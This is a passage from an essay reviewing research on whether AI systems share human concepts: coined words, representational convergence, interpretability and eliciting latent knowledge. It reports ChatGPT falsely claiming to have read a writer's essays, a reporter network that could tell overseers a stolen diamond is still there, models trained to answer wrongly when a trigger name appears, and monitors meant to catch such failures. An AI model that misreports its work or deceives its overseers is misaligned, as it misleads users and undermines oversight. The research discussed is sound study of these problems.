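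The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the first filter removed those that another network had failed to learn. The remaining concepts may not have been alien, since the players and the program shared the board, the pieces and the rules, and the researchers explained some of the positions in ordinary chess terms. A new combination of familiar ideas can surprise a world-class player even if it can be put into words. The result suggests that experts can learn some of what a machine has discovered on its own, in a game where everyone agrees what the objects are.

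### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people should coin words for AI concepts that have no human equivalent. The paper starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treats understanding AI as a communication problem. New words could name machine concepts that people need to learn, or human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

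Their method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary and gives it its own list of numbers, like every other word. The researchers then train the model on requests that contain the word, paired with responses that have some property, and adjust only those numbers. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, the word can work only by drawing on abilities the model already had. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

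Later in 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord extended the method to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They also asked the model to explain the new words in English. To check an explanation, they substituted it for the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This is a better test than judging whether the explanation sounds plausible, because the model could produce a sensible definition unrelated to how the word affected it.

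Some of the explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. For example, "lack" made a model give short answers. A user who learns this can ask for a "lack answer" when she wants a brief one. She can then influence the model reliably, but she may not have found a concept, because the word could have this effect through an accident of training, much as a noise might make a dog sit without meaning "sit" to the dog.

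In these experiments, the researchers chose most of the properties themselves, and English already had words for them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model can attach a new word to a human category than that people can learn a category from a model. A new word can also be useful without expressing a concept foreign to humans, as "doomscrolling" is, although anyone can explain it in older words. A stronger test would start with a category that a model had developed by itself, teach people a word for it from examples, and check whether they could apply the word to new cases that they couldn't classify using any paraphrase.

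### "I", "believe" and "pain"

When people and AI systems use the same familiar word, a difference in meaning can go unnoticed. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her, "I am actually reading them—every word." But it hadn't retrieved the essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call ChatGPT's claim false only if we give "reading" its ordinary meaning.

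Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who has long written about how well words for human minds apply to unfamiliar ones, gives the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, and when the user gives up, it names one that fits all its answers. If the user makes it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In a basic chatbot, nothing had fixed the object in advance, so "I have thought of something" wasn't true in the usual sense. A system that writes private notes before it replies could choose an object in those notes, and the sentence might then be true.

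In English, "I" refers to whoever is speaking. If a chatbot's "I" follows the same rule, the difficulty is identifying the speaker. A person normally has one body, one memory and one conversation at a time, but a single trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once, with no memory of one in another. If the chatbot writes, "I have never discussed this before," the sentence may be true if "I" refers to whatever takes part in this conversation, and false if it refers to the trained model. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers several candidates for the self of such a system and finds that none behaves much like a human self. Alternatively, the chatbot's "I" could be a different concept, perhaps "the character in this conversation", which is easy to miss because the word is the same.

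"Believe" also allows both readings. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because it only models which words are likely to follow others and can't check them against the world. He thought the word became more appropriate as engineers connected models to cameras, tools and other sources of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act for belief. If a system gives the same diagnosis however a doctor phrases her question, and recommends treatment accordingly, it meets much of this standard, and the human concept seems to apply to a new case. If the diagnosis changes with the phrasing, "I believe" may mean little more than "this answer is likely here". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping words like "belief" for carefully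 specified functional roles, which would at least let readers know which meaning was intended.

"Pain" is harder, because people agree less about what would justify using the word. They extend it to animals very different from themselves, and an octopus that guards a wound and avoids the place where it was hurt gives them reason to. Shanahan, drawing on Wittgenstein, emphasises that we come to see other creatures as conscious by living and interacting with them in a common world. We cannot encounter a chatbot without a body in this way, and Shanahan thinks that trying to describe its possible experience "stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point".

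Suppose a chatbot writes, "I am in pain." If "pain" has its human meaning, the sentence is true only if something in the system is sufficiently like the pain of people and animals. The sentence is weak evidence of that, since a system trained on human writing could produce it either way. If "pain" refers to some state that only the machine has, such as one that makes it end abusive conversations, the sentence could be true, but a user who felt sorry for the system might have misunderstood it.

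Davidson would say that nothing forces us to choose between a strange belief and a strange concept. The ordinary meaning of "pain" still seems the better default here, because the system is writing English to people who will take the word in its usual sense. A researcher who found a state that doesn't fit this meaning would do better to give it a new name and use examples to teach people when it occurs than to keep calling it pain.

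## What comparison and inspection of AI systems show

Researchers have to find a state that only a machine has, and learn when it occurs, before anyone can name it. They look for such states by comparing AI systems with each other or with people, and by examining the inside of a single network. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. Two systems have similar geometry if they treat the same inputs as close together or far apart. They have the same categories if they draw boundaries in the same places, so that, for example, both group bats with mice and not with robins. They have the same reference if their words or internal states are about the same things.

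Systems with similar geometry can still have different categories, just as two people can agree about which colours look alike and disagree about where green ends and blue begins. If Quine is right, even having the same categories doesn't guarantee the same reference, as in his example of rabbits and rabbit stages.

### How researchers measure similarity

A neural network represents a photograph as a list of numbers. We can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths, and the third number in one doesn't correspond to the third number in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same photographs, calculate how similar each network's lists are for every pair of photographs, and check whether the two tables of similarities agree.

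Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs from most to least similar in each network and correlates the two rankings. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives most weight to the main ways in which each network's activations vary, so it mostly reflects broad differences, such as that between animals and vehicles. The mutual nearest-neighbour score considers only which inputs are closest to each other. If one network places a wolf and a fox nearest to a husky, and another places a wolf and a sledge nearest, they share one neighbour out of two, so the husky scores 0.5. The overall score is the average for all the photographs. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the photographs to the vision model and their captions to the language model.

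In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine argued that children couldn't learn words without an inborn sense of which things are alike, and that people largely share this sense. He could therefore accept that similar geometry helps explain why a person and a machine apply a word to the same new cases, but he would deny that it settles what the word refers to.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

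*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were neighbours. The highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, however, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

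They gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also proved that convergence would occur in an idealised world, made up of separate events that each produce exactly one picture and one caption. In this world, certain networks learn to represent two observations, a and b, as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance would predict:

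K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This formula uses only frequencies. Because every event has its own picture and its own caption, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network therefore end up with the same table of similarities. Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

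The proof also shows why a follower of Quine could accept the hypothesis without changing their view of reference. The proof works because replacing each event with its own picture leaves all the frequencies unchanged, and Quine's proxy functions are one-to-one replacements of the same kind. The table of similarities would be the same whether we took it to be about events, pictures of events or any other such stand-ins. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still don't agree on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

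Landau and Keren (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Concept of Representation in ML* through a problem raised by Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. We could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dogs or badly lit horses and is always right. A correlation between the state and the animals fits both descriptions, and so does a similarity score. Landau and Keren suggest studying what the rest of the network does with the state, which requires inspecting the network's internals.

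### Tests of the hypothesis

Similarity scores can be high for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the similarity score CKA is positive for wide networks, which represent each input with a long list of numbers, even when their lists are unrelated. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best match will be by chance.

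To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold that about 95 per cent of the shuffled scores fell below, and counted only the part of the real score above it. For example, if the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.13. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

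The nearest-neighbour result depends on the number of items in the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a much larger collection. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

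*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million are a far stricter test than ten out of 1,024. That is true, and the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours under the same stricter test, so scale can't explain the whole drop. Longer captions didn't remove the difference either. With captions of up to 500 words, the agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent measured by RSA.

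Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, better reasoning no longer went with greater similarity to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the image. With careful descriptions written by people, language models' scores on a broad knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with their similarity to a vision model, and still at 0.59 when the descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with that similarity. Vision and language models reached nearest-neighbour scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests used 1,024 items at a time, so they don't resolve the objection about larger collections.

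Similar geometry may not result from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864 with one another, while trained models scored 0.612. This is probably because almost any network of this design produces similar representations for sentences that share many words. Taken together, the tests suggest that vision and language models match more closely on broad similarities than on fine ones. Few of the tests compare the models with people.

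### Translating between models without paired examples

Many programs search for passages with similar meanings by representing each passage as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings from different models cannot be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both.

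Vec2vec converts embeddings from either model into a common format and then into the other model's format. The researchers trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages. They rewarded it when an embedding translated into the other format and back ended up close to the original, and when embeddings that were similar before translation were still similar afterwards. They also trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and rewarded vec2vec when that network misclassified its translations as real.

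The researchers then tested whether each translated embedding was closer to the right passage than to any of the other 8,191 in its group. For models built on different underlying networks, this was true of 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair, while untranslated embeddings did no better than chance. The system was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where the figure for such pairs ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Training was also unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts.

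Vec2vec's task was in one respect harder than the one Quine gave his linguist, because it had no shared observations to start from, while the linguist could see what speakers were responding to. It could succeed only because patterns in human writing are irregular enough to identify many passages by their relations to others. If writing about food had exactly the same structure as writing about music, the system could have swapped the two without any sign of a mistake.

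The result is compatible with Quine's thesis, which concerns cases where no fact determines the correct translation. In this experiment there is a fact about which passage produced each embedding, and the researchers used it to score the translations. The system also matches whole passages, and a proxy function would change what every word in a passage referred to without changing the passage. The experiment is strong evidence that models trained on human text have similar geometry. It doesn't show whether the method would work between a person and a machine, because nobody can yet read a person's thoughts as a list of numbers.

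### Comparing models with people

Researchers can compare people with models by giving both the same task. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues used an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and a model that also accepts images. They then found the 66 numbers for each object that best predicted these choices. Many of the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how closely the object was related to animals or food, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgments. The numbers also corresponded to activity in areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces.

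These 66 numbers summarise the models' answers, so they might not correspond to anything inside the models. Quine's linguist could have run the same experiment with foreign speakers. She would have learned that they saw the same similarities between things as she did, which would make her translations more likely to work, but she wouldn't have learned what their words referred to. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models' internal representations also predict human judgments and match patterns of brain activity.

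The match is weaker for some kinds of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models matched people closely on qualities such as emotion, but less closely on those that involve the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the study links this to GPT-4's training on images. Both models are now old, and many current ones are also trained on images.

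In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested categories more directly, using 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from three psychological studies of the 1970s. For each of more than 40 models, they took the internal list of numbers for each word and used a standard program to sort the words into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the lists at the models' input and about 0.55 for those at the best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and did as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

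People also consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin as an example of a bird. The models captured little of this. For most of them, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the closeness of each word to its category in the model was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. The method may favour this result. Their measure of efficiency depends partly on how close together a category's members lie in the model's own numerical representations, and the clustering program chooses clusters whose members lie close together, so human categories could hardly score better. The test also used only single words and models whose internals the researchers could access, which excluded systems such as GPT-5 and Claude.

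A score of 0.55 is evidence that models and people partly share categories. It may underestimate the overlap, because a model could represent the boundary between birds and other animals in a way that this kind of clustering misses. It could also overestimate how much the shared categories matter, since a cluster may not affect what the model does. Rane and colleagues point out that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses concepts as people do. Even a score of 1 wouldn't establish what the words refer to.

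### Whether inspection removes indeterminacy

Researchers who have a copy of a neural network can record the activity of every unit as it runs. They can also change one state, leave everything else alone and see what happens. Quine's linguist could do neither with a speaker. Quine doubted that brain science would settle what people mean, but his critics can reply that he never had records like these. Networks therefore offer a way to test his doubts, which would look much weaker if a complete record always supported a single interpretation.

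In at least some small networks, inspection doesn't identify a single explanation of how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the usual test for whether a network is carrying out an algorithm, which is to change the network's internal states and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

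One mechanism can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each high or low, and its output is high if at least one input is high. If "high" means true, the unit computes "or", but if "high" means false, its output is true only when both inputs are true, so it computes "and". Measuring the unit itself gives no reason to prefer either reading. Like a proxy function, changing the reading swaps the two values everywhere and leaves the pattern intact.

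But suppose the unit is connected to a door. Each of its two inputs is high when someone holds a valid badge up to its reader, and a high output opens the door. We would then naturally say that the door opens if either badge is valid. This is the kind of evidence Landau and Keren recommend, because it concerns what the rest of the system does with a state. A follower of Quine would answer that we have again taken our own words, "badge" and "door", at face value. Doing so is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know who can open the door.

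The experiments of Méloux and colleagues show that access to every internal state of a network isn't enough to interpret it. We also need a standard for what counts as a good interpretation, and Quine's critics and followers disagree about that standard. But the experiments don't establish Quine's thesis. If two parts of a network can each do the same job, for example, one may be a spare, and the explanations that cite each part are both true. The results also come from tiny networks, and a large one that has to do many things at once may allow fewer explanations. Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

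Inspection can still answer questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a network links separate features to a single object. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found such a link in language models. They gave a model sentences that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Inside the model, each name and its matching country shared a pattern of activity. When the researchers swapped the patterns, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. These patterns function partly like bound variables, but they don't determine whether the model's "Alice" refers to a person or to a temporal stage of a person.

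### From internal states to beliefs

Researchers can't tell what a system thinks about diamonds just by finding a state that corresponds to "diamond". The state might occur when the system believes that a diamond is in the room, doubts it or reads the word. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025), David Chalmers therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which would explain a system in terms of its attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards complete propositions. He sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes. For example, an entry might be that the system is 90 per cent confident that it is hot outside.

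He assesses several existing methods as steps towards this. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's internal states. A probe needs examples labelled by people, so it finds only categories that people already have. It can also find information that the network never uses, a limitation that the theorems about natural latents share. Sparse autoencoders break each internal state into a few components drawn from a large set learned without labels. This could reveal unfamiliar categories, as the study of AlphaZero tried to do, but someone still has to work out what each component means. Researchers can also read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, although it may leave out what led to the answer.

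A thought log would be a kind of translation manual, because it would pair a machine's states with English sentences. Quine could therefore say that two logs might fit everything a system does and still conflict. But he would have to take seriously a log that let researchers predict what the system would do after they changed one of its states, because it would have passed many more tests than any manual for a human language.

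Another approach is to ask the system about its own states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. In those trials, the state affected the report, so the model wasn't just repeating what people say about their thoughts. But Lindsey chose concepts that have English names, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could describe a state that has no name.

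### A reporter that translates and one that imitates

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge explains why training a system to report what it knows may fail. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI's owners add a second component, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer.

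If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the AI's internal states may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because the AI needed to model the theft to predict the image. A reporter that translates those states will answer that the diamond is gone. But the reporter could instead have learnt to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, and would then answer that the diamond is still there. The two reporters give the same answers in training, because the owners used only cases where people get the answer right. The owners can add harder cases, but only those that some person can judge.

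The problem is worse if the AI doesn't share our ontology. If it has a state that corresponds closely to "diamond", translation is simple and training might well find the translation. But if it represents the vault in some unfamiliar way, translating that into statements about diamonds could be complicated. Imitating a person might then be easier for the reporter than translating, especially if the AI already models people well.

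Unlike Quine's problem, this one comes from a lack of evidence during training, since opening the vault would reveal that one reporter was wrong. If two reporters disagreed only about whether the AI's states represented a diamond or a series of diamond stages, the owners could safely ignore the disagreement. Cases between these two matter more. For example, if a machine replaced the diamond's atoms one by one, people might disagree about whether it was still the same diamond, and translating the AI's states couldn't settle the question for them.

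Researchers have since tried to find a model's knowledge without relying on people's answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern inside language models that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does. Across several models, this gave slightly more accurate answers than asking the models directly. But many things other than truth fit this pattern. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each question, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the truth. It could also find the beliefs of a person watching the camera, since those fit the pattern too.

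Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in 2023 with models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained a probe on questions without Bob, where the models answered correctly, and then used it on questions with Bob. On a standard measure of accuracy, the probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the models' incorrect and correct answers, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is encouraging because the probe's output still tracked the truth when the models' answers didn't. But the researchers knew the right answers and asked about matters that people and models describe in the same terms, such as arithmetic. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a model whose categories are known to differ from ours, and such a test would be hard to score.

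ARC has also explored a method that might not need a translation. Researchers would first find an explanation of why the AI normally predicts an image with a diamond in it. In ordinary cases, the explanation would involve whatever internal states correspond to the diamond being there. If the AI later predicted the same image for a different reason, a monitor would raise an alarm. The owners wouldn't know what had happened, but they would know to open the vault and look. The method depends on finding explanations that distinguish normal reasons from abnormal ones, and work by Méloux and colleagues suggests that even a small network's behavior can be explained in several ways.
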